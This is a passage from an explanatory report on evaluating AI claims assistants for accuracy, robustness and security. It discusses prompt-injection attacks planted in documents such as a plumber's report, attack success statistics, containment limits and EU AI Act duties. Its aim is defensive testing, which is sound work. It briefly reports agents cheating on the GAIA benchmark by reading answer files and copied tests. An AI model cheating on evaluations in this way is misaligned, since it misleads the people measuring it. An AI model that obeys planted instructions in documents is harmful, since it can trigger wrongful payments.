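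Independent results are a better starting point for choosing a model because one organisation tests every model the same way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site launched in late 2026, keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. The figure was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that companies can run themselves. An insurer considering such a model would need strong protections around it.

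### If no test can prove security

Testing can't prove the assistant secure, because nobody can try every possible wording, and developers don't claim that it can. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker is a meaningful risk.

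A test can still support a narrower statement. For example, the insurer might report that two testers who had a customer's access and knew the defences made 3,000 attempts over five days without causing a forbidden payment (illustrative figures). If the attempts were roughly independent, this puts those testers' success rate below about 0.1%. The insurer can repeat the test on the next version, with the same access and time, to see whether the system has become easier to attack.

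A better attacker may turn up, so the insurer also needs to limit what a successful attack can achieve. For example, besides the €1,000 review limit, ordinary code could cap automatic payments at €20,000 a day and allow them only to a bank account registered before the damage occurred. Even if every attack succeeded, the insurer would lose no more than €20,000 a day through automatic payments, and an attacker could not redirect an honest customer's money to a new account.

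Other designs restrict how untrusted text can influence an agent's actions. PYMNTS describes FIDES, a Microsoft approach that tracks where information comes from and uses fixed rules to block indirect injections. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend keeping untrusted input away from the part that decides the system's next action. This is difficult for a claims assistant because the plumber's report is untrusted but has to affect the decision. The insurer could let the model extract facts from the report, such as the date and cause of the damage, and have separate code apply the policy rules. An attacker could still plant a false cause but could no longer give the assistant a new task.

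Limits also have drawbacks. A lower payment cap sends more honest claims to handlers, and the cap does not stop the assistant from revealing personal data in a reply.

The insurer can test the limits on the model's actions without searching for wording that might fool it. The tester replaces the model with a short program that always requests the worst action available, such as paying the full €2,400 to an unknown account or looking up a stranger's policy. If the surrounding software refuses each request, those protections don't depend on the model resisting manipulation. If a request goes through, the insurer can fix the gap before an attacker manipulates the model into making the same request.

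## Whether a high accuracy score predicts the other two results

Robustness and security tests take far more work than an accuracy test, so the insurer would avoid much of that work if a high accuracy score guaranteed good results on the other two. This is plausible because a model that interprets claims well might also read past a typo, flag a policy with no exclusions as odd, and ignore a plumber's instruction to approve a payment because a plumber has no authority to give it.

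Rabanser and colleagues respond to this objection in their study of agent reliability. They agree that a model that was right every time would also be perfectly consistent. But current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and a model that scores high on ordinary input can still do much worse when the input changes slightly.

In some experiments, more capable models also resist manipulation better. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in a simulated store that steers them away from the best purchase. At a low reasoning setting, the three GPT-5.6 models, from smallest to largest, made the best purchase 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of the time. At a high setting, the largest reached 90%. But three sizes of the older GPT-5 all scored 0%, and agents still did worse in this store than on the same decisions without the steering.

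### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions for a general assistant from GAIA. These may require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second came from τ-bench and simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

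Each agent attempted every task five times without changes. The team then changed the conditions in three ways:

- It gave the agents five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- It changed the format of data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently.
- It injected tool faults with a probability of 20% per call.

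For each change, the researchers calculated the robustness ratio (the share of normal accuracy kept).

Their overall reliability score averages robustness with consistency and predictability. Consistency depends partly on whether repeated runs have the same outcome. If a share *p* of a task's five runs succeeds, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when all or none succeed and 0.36 when four do. Predictability compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. The team also measured safety, such as how often an agent refunded the wrong amount, but left it out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

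Accuracy rose steadily with newer models. Overall reliability rose much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The four agents below are from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, and include the most and least accurate of the 15:

| Accuracy | Share kept with paraphrases | Share kept with tool faults | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
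| 80.0% | 90% | 100% | 0.85 |
| 52.8% | 76% | 88% | 0.73 |
| 50.3% | 96% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 16.7% | 83% | 100% | 0.69 |

The two agents in the middle are almost equally accurate, but when users phrase the task differently, one loses 24% of its accuracy and the other loses 4%. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the share of it that an agent keeps when tasks are paraphrased is only 0.12, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the task, as happened with the false alarms in metamorphic testing, so part of the loss may not be due to the agents.

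With tool faults, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, and the correlation between this result and accuracy is 0.05. The low correlation is poor evidence that accuracy and robustness to tool faults are unrelated, because a test that nearly every agent passes can't separate good agents from bad ones.

Overall reliability, however, has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy. Much of this correlation comes from how the researchers calculate predictability, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (0 or 1). An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, even though its confidence is useless for spotting mistakes. Whether the reliability gains count as small also depends partly on these definitions, because a point of accuracy and a point of reliability are different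 units.

The team also discovered that agents could cheat on GAIA. The agents could read a directory that held a file containing the answer, and some went to websites that host copies of the test. The researchers closed these gaps for the final version. An agent that looks up the answers will seem both accurate and robust, so leaks like these can create a false link between accuracy and robustness.

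The team did not attack the agents, so the study provides no evidence about security.

### Why two tests of tool faults disagree

The Princeton agents kept about 97% of their accuracy on average when tools failed. In the MCP-Injector experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, agents kept only 40% of their score. The tests differed in almost every respect:

| | Rabanser and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues |
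|---|---|---|
| When faults occur | On 20% of calls, before automatic retries | Usually from the first call onwards |
| How long they last | One call | Permanent in 91% of the profile |
| Main faults | Time-outs, server errors, rate limits | Error messages |
| Models | 15 commercial models | Two open models |
| Score | Share of tasks solved | Quality from 0 to 10, judged by a language model |

The figure of 20% overstates how many faults the Princeton agents saw. According to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the injection program retries each failed call by itself, up to three times, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that all three fail is:

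0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

A fault therefore reaches the agent on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.105). In a task with eight calls, the chance that at least one fault reaches the agent is about 16%, compared with 83% if every injected fault did. The Princeton scores show that agents cope with rare, brief faults, but provide little evidence about how they handle the permanent faults that MCP-Injector mostly used.

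How far scores fall also depends on the task. With MCP-Injector, they fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about video games, but by 19% on unit conversions, which a model can often do from memory. The experiment can't show whether better models are more robust, because its two models had similar scores without faults (8.37 and 8.13 out of 10 on completed runs).

*AgentCheck* (2026) reports results for the same agents under different faults, which removes most of these differences. Five agents passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 cases when the tools failed, but only about 4.8 out of 10 when the tools returned poor-quality data. One of the Gemini agents passed all 40 tool-failure cases and 19 of the 40 poor-data cases, while a DeepSeek agent passed 39 and 29. An insurer looking only at tool failures would rate these two agents about equal and miss the large difference in how they handle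 poor data. A robustness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which faults were tested.

### Accuracy under stress and accuracy lost

The Princeton results look very different when agents are compared by how many paraphrased tasks they get right instead of by the share of accuracy they lose. Multiplying each agent's accuracy by the share it kept gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on paraphrases, and this estimate correlates with ordinary accuracy at about 0.98. The most accurate agent stays far ahead of the least accurate, falling from 80% to about 72% while the other falls from 16.7% to about 14%.

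Researchers have seen a similar pattern in image recognition. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many classifiers on ordinary test images and on images from different sources. Classifiers that were more accurate on the ordinary images were usually more accurate on the unfamiliar ones too, and the relationship was nearly a straight line once the scores were rescaled. There were exceptions, including some kinds of artificially damaged images. Ordinary accuracy can thus help predict which model will do better on unfamiliar data. The insurer also needs to know whether its own 92% will fall to 90% or to 60%, which it can't tell from a ranking.

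For agents, accuracy scores can fail to predict even which model will do better when its information is flawed. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, gave ten recent models 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and another 25 that required a range of software. They then removed information, added irrelevant information or made some of it wrong, changing only one source at a time, such as the user's request or the description of a tool. Every model did worse on both sets after the changes. Two models had the same original score of 64 on the professional tasks, but one lost 15.5% of it and the other 43.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score of all, 88, and fell to 47, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 84 to about 80. With so few tasks, luck may have raised the Flash model's original score and exaggerated its fall, but probably not by anything close to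 41 points.

Xu and colleagues also compared the losses with a published index of general capability. The correlation across all ten models was weak and not statistically significant, although the three most capable models lost less than half as much on average as the other seven, which supports the case for a single score. The models' robustness rankings on the two sets of tasks were almost unrelated, so an insurer couldn't even rely on a robustness result from a different kind of work.

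One reason models with equal scores behave differently is underspecification, which means that many different models can fit the training data and pass the test. Chance partly decides which one training produces. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of the same model on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test but differed much more on stress tests. For example, models that detected eye disease equally well on the ordinary test varied in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

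Suppose the insurer trains two form readers that both get 98% of clean forms right. One has learned to find the policy number by its label, and the other by its position on the page. The accuracy test can't distinguish them, because the number is always in the same place on the clean forms. When a customer scans a form slightly off-centre, the second reader picks up the wrong digits.

### Capability and resistance to attack

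If more capable models were more secure, attack success would fall as capability rose, giving a negative correlation. In the competition with 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3), meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time if there were no real link. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.74 to 0.29, which is compatible with a strong link, no link, or a weak link in the opposite direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the capable models but was the most vulnerable.

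*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by the organisers of the 2025 competition, reached much the same conclusion. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but exceptions were common enough that the paper reports "minimal to no consistent correlation".

Small models from different developers can differ widely in how well they resist attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) found that indirect prompt injections succeeded 8.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 33.8% against GPT-4o-mini and 41.9% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Although Haiku resisted most attacks, it completed 52.6% of users' tasks when attacked, compared with 75.0% otherwise. An insurer using it might avoid wrong payments but end up with many unfinished claims.

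Very weak models complicate the comparison because they may be unable to do what an attacker wants. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that attacks on a tiny Qwen model succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but the model completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks. Such models can even reverse the correlation. In 2022 experiments described in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), attacks succeeded 24.3% of the time against the largest GPT-3 model and 7.9% against the much smaller GPT-2. These models are long obsolete, and the pattern wasn't uniform, since one smaller version of GPT-3 seemed more vulnerable than a larger one.

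Vulnerability may therefore rise and then fall, as models first become able to follow an attacker's instructions and later learn to ignore them. A single correlation would not show this pattern. A newer model may also resist attacks because its developer trained it against them, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and that training does not necessarily make it better at reading claims.

Extra reasoning has also had mixed effects. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resisted many kinds of attack better when given more computing time to answer, but some attacks worked just as well. Increasing model size alone had brought little improvement. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly, and extra reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

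### The older dispute over a trade-off

Researchers in image recognition once argued over whether accuracy and resistance to attack might conflict. In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed an example in which the two must conflict. Each item has one strong clue, which points to the right answer with probability *p*, and many weak clues, each only slightly better than chance. A classifier can get nearly every item right by adding up the weak clues. But an attacker who may change every clue by a tiny amount can make all the weak clues favor the wrong answer, while the strong clue remains reliable.

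They proved a limit for this example. If a classifier is wrong on a share *δ* of ordinary items, then:

**Accuracy under attack** ≤ *δp* / (1 − *p*)

If the strong clue is right 95% of the time, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can be right on at most 19% of attacked items (0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05). A classifier that used only the strong clue would be right 95% of the time with or without the attack. The most accurate classifier is therefore a bad choice if anyone is likely to attack it.

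In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues disputed that real images are like this. They measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard collections and found them too large for an attacker to bridge with the small changes that researchers usually allow. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust in principle, and they attributed the trade-off seen in practice to training methods. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which concerns an invented set of data. Neither result applies directly to prompt injection, where the attacker can write whole paragraphs.

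According to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, measures that make models more robust against attack often reduce their ordinary accuracy, although extra computing time improved both.

### What a correlation permits for one system

Even a strong correlation leaves a lot of uncertainty about an individual system. If *r* is the correlation between capability and attack success, then knowing a model's capability reduces the spread of likely attack success rates to:

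**Remaining spread** = √(1 − *r*²) × original spread

With the correlation of −0.31 from the 2026 competition, knowing models' capability still leaves 95% of the spread in their attack success rates. Even a correlation of −0.9 would leave 44%. If attack success rates among the insurer's candidate models had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (an illustrative figure), knowing their capability would reduce it to about 4.8 points with the weaker correlation and 2.2 with the stronger.

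The insurer can reasonably use accuracy to decide which models to test first. It can also reject a model with very low accuracy without testing its robustness, because an assistant that gets 60% of clean claims right is unlikely to do much better on damaged ones. But it still needs to test high-scoring models for robustness and security. The tiny Qwen model shows that low accuracy doesn't predict poor security.

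These correlations also compare models, but many failures start elsewhere in the system. In the kitchen claim, the database timed out and the model received an empty list of exclusions. A more accurate model would have received the same list and would probably have approved the same payment.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) therefore want any claim of reliability to be based on measurements of the exact configuration in use, and the affected parts to be retested whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow change. A change that raises accuracy can make another property worse. Suppose the claims assistant refers too many valid claims because it doubts plumbers' reports, and the team adds an instruction to trust them. Accuracy might rise from 92% to 94% (illustrative figures), but the white text in the kitchen claim would then be more likely to work.

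## Why teams tend to test only accuracy

A team that tests only accuracy doesn't learn how robust or secure its system is, because a good accuracy score doesn't reliably predict either. It is hard to say how many teams do this. The best evidence comes from open-source projects, whose tests anyone can read, and it supports only part of the claim that teams tend to test only accuracy. These projects rarely test with hostile text, but about half have no visible accuracy test either. Most of them test ordinary code instead.

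### What open-source projects test

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects. Each had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026, and each let a language model take some kind of action, such as running commands or browsing the web. Reviewers read the documentation, code, settings and tests, and recorded which kinds of test each project had:

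| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests of the code | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection and similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

A project can appear in several rows. The conventional tests check, for example, that the software saves a setting or reads a tool's reply correctly. An accuracy test would normally appear in the third row, which covers runs where the model chooses its own steps. Since that row also includes simulated attacks, at most about half of the projects have a visible accuracy test.

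The 60.5% for security is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the examples that Dai and colleagues give are tests of the controls around the model. One project checks that its browser agent can't open forbidden websites and that the software removes passwords from a page before the model reads it. Such tests are valuable, but they don't show whether hostile text can steer the model into a harmful action that the controls allow.

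In 45 projects, the reviewers saw a path by which untrusted text, such as a web page, could influence a later action. Of these, 44 (97.8%) had no prompt-injection test. Seven of the eight projects that did have such tests were outside this group, so the reviewers probably missed some exposed projects.

Dai and colleagues conclude that tests rarely target boundary, adversarial or multi-step failures. They use "boundary" to mean a limit on the agent's authority, not a boundary value in a claim form. The claims assistant would fail a boundary test if a payment above €1,000 went out without a handler's approval. The study has no separate count for malformed input or broken tools, so it doesn't show how many projects test robustness.

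A team can also have tests that check very little. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten large agent projects, focusing on the code that depends on a model's output. In the claims assistant, this would include the code that turns the model's reply into a payment order. On average, the projects' own tests ran only 44% of these lines. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the tests caught 34% of them. The tests covered code for fixed choices, such as which tool to call, better than code for open-ended output.

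Coverage varied widely around these averages, from 5% to 93% of the lines. Xiong and colleagues chose only popular projects with working tests, so less popular projects may well do worse.

The pattern predates AI agents. In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2024) read the tests of 11 projects in fields such as autonomous driving and voice recognition. Security and privacy accounted for 2% of testing in computer vision and less than 1% in language software. But negative testing, which checks that software handles bad input and errors properly, was among the most common strategies, so these teams did test part of robustness, at least for individual pieces of code.

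In a 2025 study of agent software, Mohammed Mehedi Hasan and colleagues found that more than 70% of testing effort went into predictable parts, such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went into the part where a model plans what to do, and about 1% of tests concerned prompts.

### What public code cannot show

A project without a public attack test may still have a private one. An insurer would never publish its customers' claims, so it would keep its accuracy test private. It would also keep a hired attacker's report private, because the report would show others how to break in. Dai and colleagues warn that public code may omit hosted services, the model provider's protections and the settings a company uses in practice. The projects they studied also include a large share of coding and browser agents, which have little in common with insurance software.

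The review could also overstate how much testing teams do, because the reviewers recorded only whether a test file was present, and a file may sit in a project for a year without anyone running it. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often two reviewers would have labelled the same project differently.

Surveys can reach private companies, though not easily. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined 20 detailed case studies with a survey advertised for three months through conferences, an online course and professional networks. The survey received 306 valid responses, but only 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use. People who attend events about agents and volunteer for a survey may also be more careful or more enthusiastic than average. Neither public code nor a survey like this reliably shows what share of companies test only accuracy.

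### Accuracy has the data and the answers

An insurer that wants to test accuracy already has thousands of old claims, and its handlers can judge what the right decision was. For a robustness test, it has to invent broken claims and decide what behaviour it would accept. For a security test, it needs someone to play the attacker.

Ready-made tests have also focused on accuracy. In *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*, Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024) examined OpenCompass, a popular collection of 76 public benchmarks, and found that 74 tested correctness, one tested fairness and one tested robustness. The robustness benchmark, AdvGLUE, uses text that researchers altered to fool models, so it would count as a security test under this report's definitions. The collection therefore had no test of how models handle accidental problems. Hudson and colleagues also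 reviewed five popular testing tools, all of which could check correctness.

That was in early 2024, and many of the fault and attack tests described in earlier sections are newer. Benchmarks for robustness and security also existed outside the collection by then. But a team that picked the most popular option would have ended up testing accuracy.

Old data also lack some of the failures that matter most. When only people read plumbers' reports, nobody had a reason to hide instructions for a language model in them, so even a large sample of claims from before the assistant existed will contain almost no prompt injections. Rerunning a claim that arrived during a database outage last March won't reproduce the outage either. Even an archive from the assistant's first year could mislead, because an attack nobody noticed would be recorded as an ordinary payment.

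### Testers favour cases that should work

People checking an idea tend to try examples that should confirm it. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many suspected "even numbers going up by two", tried sets like 8, 10, 12, were told that these obeyed the rule, and announced their guess. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers. They could have discovered their mistake by trying 1, 2, 3, which breaks the suspected rule but obeys the actual one.

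*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports substantial evidence of the same habit from two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software. For a companion paper, *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994), the researchers asked testers to think aloud as they worked. The testers took their ideas about what to try from the program's written specification, so the researchers stress that specifications should be complete.

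*Confirmation bias and time pressure*, by Salman, Turhan and colleagues, defines confirmation bias as designing relatively more test cases that are consistent with the specification than cases that are inconsistent with it. A team can measure this habit by counting both kinds in its own tests. If 35 of 40 tests of a claim form use valid claims (illustrative figures), the team has probably neglected invalid ones, since there are many more ways to fill in a form incorrectly than correctly.

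These experiments concerned ordinary software, and the 1994 ones are more than thirty years old, so applying them to AI teams takes some guesswork. The bias can't do much harm within a good accuracy test, because the tester draws the claims at random. It could matter earlier, when the team decides which kinds of test to run. A team whose specification is only "approve valid claims and refer the rest" will find plenty of claims to try, but nothing in it will prompt them to test what happens when a database returns an empty list.

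### Few teams have seen an attack

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Only 24 of them (17.3%) said that someone or something had got around one of their AI systems, and only five (3.6%) described what the researchers classed as an attack on the machine learning itself. Not all five were clear-cut. Two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In another, workers who feared that automation would replace them stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

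Respondents who had experienced such an incident reported more protective measures, such as plans for responding to one. So did those who expected to become a target and those whose organisations had used machine learning for longer. Company size made no significant difference. Companies may protect themselves only after an attack, or those with better protection may notice more attacks. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The survey also counted all kinds of protective measures, not just tests.

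Those who considered an attack irrelevant usually gave a reason. When Grosse and colleagues asked about poisoned training data, the most common answer was that no outsider could reach the data. Others doubted that anyone would bother. These can be good reasons, since a threat model is supposed to rule out some attackers, but teams have to check them again when the system changes. An insurer might correctly say that no outsider could reach its model for forecasting next year's storm damage, but the same reason wouldn't apply to the claims assistant, which accepts documents from anyone with a policy.

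The survey predates the spread of language-model agents, so the share of people who have seen an attack may now be higher. Its other findings, particularly those on skills, may be less out of date. While 82% of respondents said they were knowledgeable about machine learning, only 34.5% said the same of security and 28.7% of attacks on machine learning. Those who knew about such attacks were more concerned about them.

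In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) similarly found that professionals with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning had no significant link with concern. With only 12 participants, this is weak evidence. For work experience, the *p*-values for security (0.035) and machine learning (0.056) were also close, despite falling on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper also cites an earlier study in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders at 28 organisations lacked the skills to secure their systems.

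Tools are now probably less scarce than people who know how to use them. AgentDojo is public, for instance, and Xiong and colleagues built a program that writes tests for the code around a model. It found 122 bugs in the projects they studied, 88 of them previously unknown. It detected only 43 of 250 past bugs from those projects, but the best existing program they compared it with detected two.

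### When a failure belongs to nobody

Divided responsibility is another plausible cause, although none of these surveys tested it. Suppose one team at the insurer chooses the model and writes its instructions, a second runs the policy database, and a third handles security. The model team will naturally measure accuracy, because that is what its work can improve. The database team checks that lookups are fast and that failures produce an error. The security team tests passwords and access rights.

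The assistant could pass all three teams' tests even though it pays for the kitchen floor whenever the lookup times out. The database reports an error, the model correctly reads the empty list it receives, and nobody breaks into the system.

A team member who sees the gap may still struggle to get money to close it. When Grosse and colleagues asked about the most pressing security challenges, eight answers were about communicating risk, and one respondent named "convincing stakeholders of the risks".

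The double meaning of "robustness" could add to the problem. If a manager asks whether anyone has tested robustness, someone who tested only altered images may say yes, and the manager may conclude that the company is ready for a database failure. Six of the survey's respondents considered altered inputs relevant but didn't regard them as a security problem. One thought they might be "a case of overfitting", where a model learns its training examples too closely. Grosse and colleagues conclude that practitioners mix up accidental failures and attacks.

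Official documents have also confused robustness with cybersecurity. According to Nolte and colleagues, the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI put resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission first moved it to cybersecurity in the 2021 draft of the AI Act. It is not known whether the confusion has ever led a team to skip a test.

### One number for the buyer

Companies that sell AI systems may also concentrate on accuracy because buyers do, though this too is conjecture. A buyer can compare two accuracy scores directly if both sellers used the same test. To compare robustness or security results, the buyer would also have to read each seller's fault profile and threat model.

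In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the general problem using the market for second-hand cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay more for the good one, and sellers have less reason to offer it. A software company that spends €50,000 (an illustrative figure) on fault injection may likewise lose a contract to a competitor that spent the same amount raising accuracy from 92% to 94%.

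Public rankings could have the same effect, since a model moves up by answering more questions correctly. However, the largest developers now publish attack success rates for their models, which suggests that some customers care about more than accuracy.

### Will companies test anyway?

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the AI Act, explains in an annex that requirements for accuracy and robustness are important because they make substandard companies improve their procedures. It also recognises the opposite view, that companies need no outside pressure because a product that fails will not sell. As Nolte and colleagues report, the annex says that a company "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works".

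The argument is convincing for some failures. When the assistant wrongly pays €2,400 for a slow leak, the insurer loses its own money and will want to know how often that happens.

It is much weaker when somebody else bears the harm. Let *c* be the yearly cost of a test, *d* the amount by which the test and the resulting repairs reduce the yearly chance of a failure, *H* the harm of that failure to the company, and *E* the harm to everyone else. Then:

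**The test pays for the company if** *dH* > *c*

**The test is worth doing overall if** *d*(*H* + *E*) > *c*

Suppose a security test costs €40,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a large leak of customer data by 5 percentage points, and that a leak would cost the insurer €300,000 and its customers €1 million. The test would save the insurer an average of €15,000 a year, which is less than the test costs. Counting the customers' losses too, it would save €65,000 a year and be worth running. If the insurer had to compensate its customers in full, a leak would cost it €1.3 million, and it would have a financial reason to run the test.

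Such harm can also be less dramatic than a data leak. An assistant that refers every claim during a database failure protects the insurer's money but makes a family with a hole in its roof wait.

The company that sells the assistant may have even less at stake than the insurer, which pays for the mistakes unless the contract says otherwise. The seller has a reputation to protect, but this mainly motivates it to prevent failures that customers notice quickly. Customers will notice wrong answers on ordinary claims within weeks, but they may not notice a weakness to prompt injection until someone exploits it. A product can therefore seem to its buyers to "actually work" for years without being secure. The Commission's argument, as Nolte and colleagues report it, concerned only accuracy and robustness.

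### When skipping the tests makes sense

A team can also have a good reason to skip these tests. For example, an early prototype of the claims assistant might read invented claims, have no access to the payment service, and show every decision to the developer who wrote it. A failure would harm nobody, and the team would probably replace the prompt and the model within a week, making any results out of date. Spending €10,000 on a professional attacker would be a waste. Even an accuracy test on 1,000 claims would be excessive, and 30 claims might be enough to show whether the idea is worth pursuing.

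Some of the 157 projects that Dai and colleagues examined may be in this position, but that can't explain most of the missing tests, because in 148 of the projects the model could choose commands that changed things on the computer where the agent ran. Most of these projects had controls instead, with 137 requiring some form of approval or authorisation and 103 isolating the agent from the rest of the computer. The controls may make up for some missing tests if a person reads each request before approving it, but someone who approves two hundred requests a day will probably stop reading them.

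The other danger is that a prototype goes into real use without further testing. A manager likes the demonstration, someone connects the prototype to the live policy database for a trial, and six months later it is paying claims. The insurer can guard against this by requiring the assistant to pass specific tests before it gets each new permission. It has to pass a test for leaks of personal data before it may read real claims, and the fault and attack tests for payments before it may pay anyone.

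### Matching remedies to causes

More tests of the same kind won't help if the cause is a lopsided archive or a missing owner. For the claims assistant, each cause suggests its own remedy:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy has ready data and answers | Build sets of broken claims and attacks with agreed outcomes, and reuse them |
| Past data lack outages and attacks | Inject faults, pay people to attack a copy, and log real incidents from the first day |
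| Testers favour cases that should work | Add to the specification what should happen when each step fails |
| Few people have seen an attack | Have someone attack a copy while the team watches |
| Security skills are scarce | Pair a model engineer with a security tester |
| Responsibility is divided | Make one person answerable for whole claims, from upload to payment |
| "Robustness" has two meanings | Ask each time whether the test concerned accidents or attackers |
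| Buyers compare one number | Ask every seller for all three results, under the same faults and attacks |
| Others bear the harm | Shift the cost to the company through contracts, liability or law |

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Kakkad and colleagues tried something close to the live attack by giving students at Carnegie Mellon University two hacking exercises that involved poisoning a model's training data. They found that the exercises were good at raising interest in such threats, but this doesn't show that the students would later test their own systems.

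Adding failure handling to the specification is probably the best place to start, because it takes little effort and testers tend to get their ideas from the specification. It also helps with divided responsibility, because once somebody has written "if the policy lookup fails, refer the claim", the next question is who will check that this happens.

Dai and colleagues recommend defining each control by what it protects rather than by the route an agent takes. If the €1,000 review limit applies only to claims from the website, a claim that arrives by email may avoid it. They also want every risky action to have a test that fails when someone removes the control. To find out whether any of its tests check the review limit, the insurer can switch the limit off in a copy of the system, run them all and see whether any fail.

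## What EU law and technical standards require

The EU AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity only from "high-risk" AI systems. These requirements, set out in Article 15, will apply to some of these systems from 2 December 2027 and to the rest from 2 August 2028. The article sets no numerical thresholds, and the European standards that should supply the detail are unfinished.

### Which systems are high-risk

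A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what it is for. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, the product route applies only if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and an outside body must assess it before sale. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* names machinery, toys and medical devices among these products.

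An AI system can also be classed as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A system on this list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people.

For insurers, Annex III covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The claims assistant decides household claims, so it is probably not high-risk. Article 15 is still a useful checklist for it, since EIOPA also expects insurers to manage accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in AI systems that are not high-risk.

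Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human review of the output does not change a system's classification, and several agents that work towards one high-risk purpose count as a single system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. An insurer therefore couldn't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having one agent score a customer's health and another turn the score into a premium.

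The provider must meet the duties in Article 15. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An insurer that builds an assistant for its own use is a provider too. The developer of the underlying language model may have separate duties under Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to protect them against intruders. Those tests don't cover the insurer's whole system.

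### The new dates and the 2026 amendment

Article 15 was originally due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026 and to the products in Annex I from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The reasons given in its preamble are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

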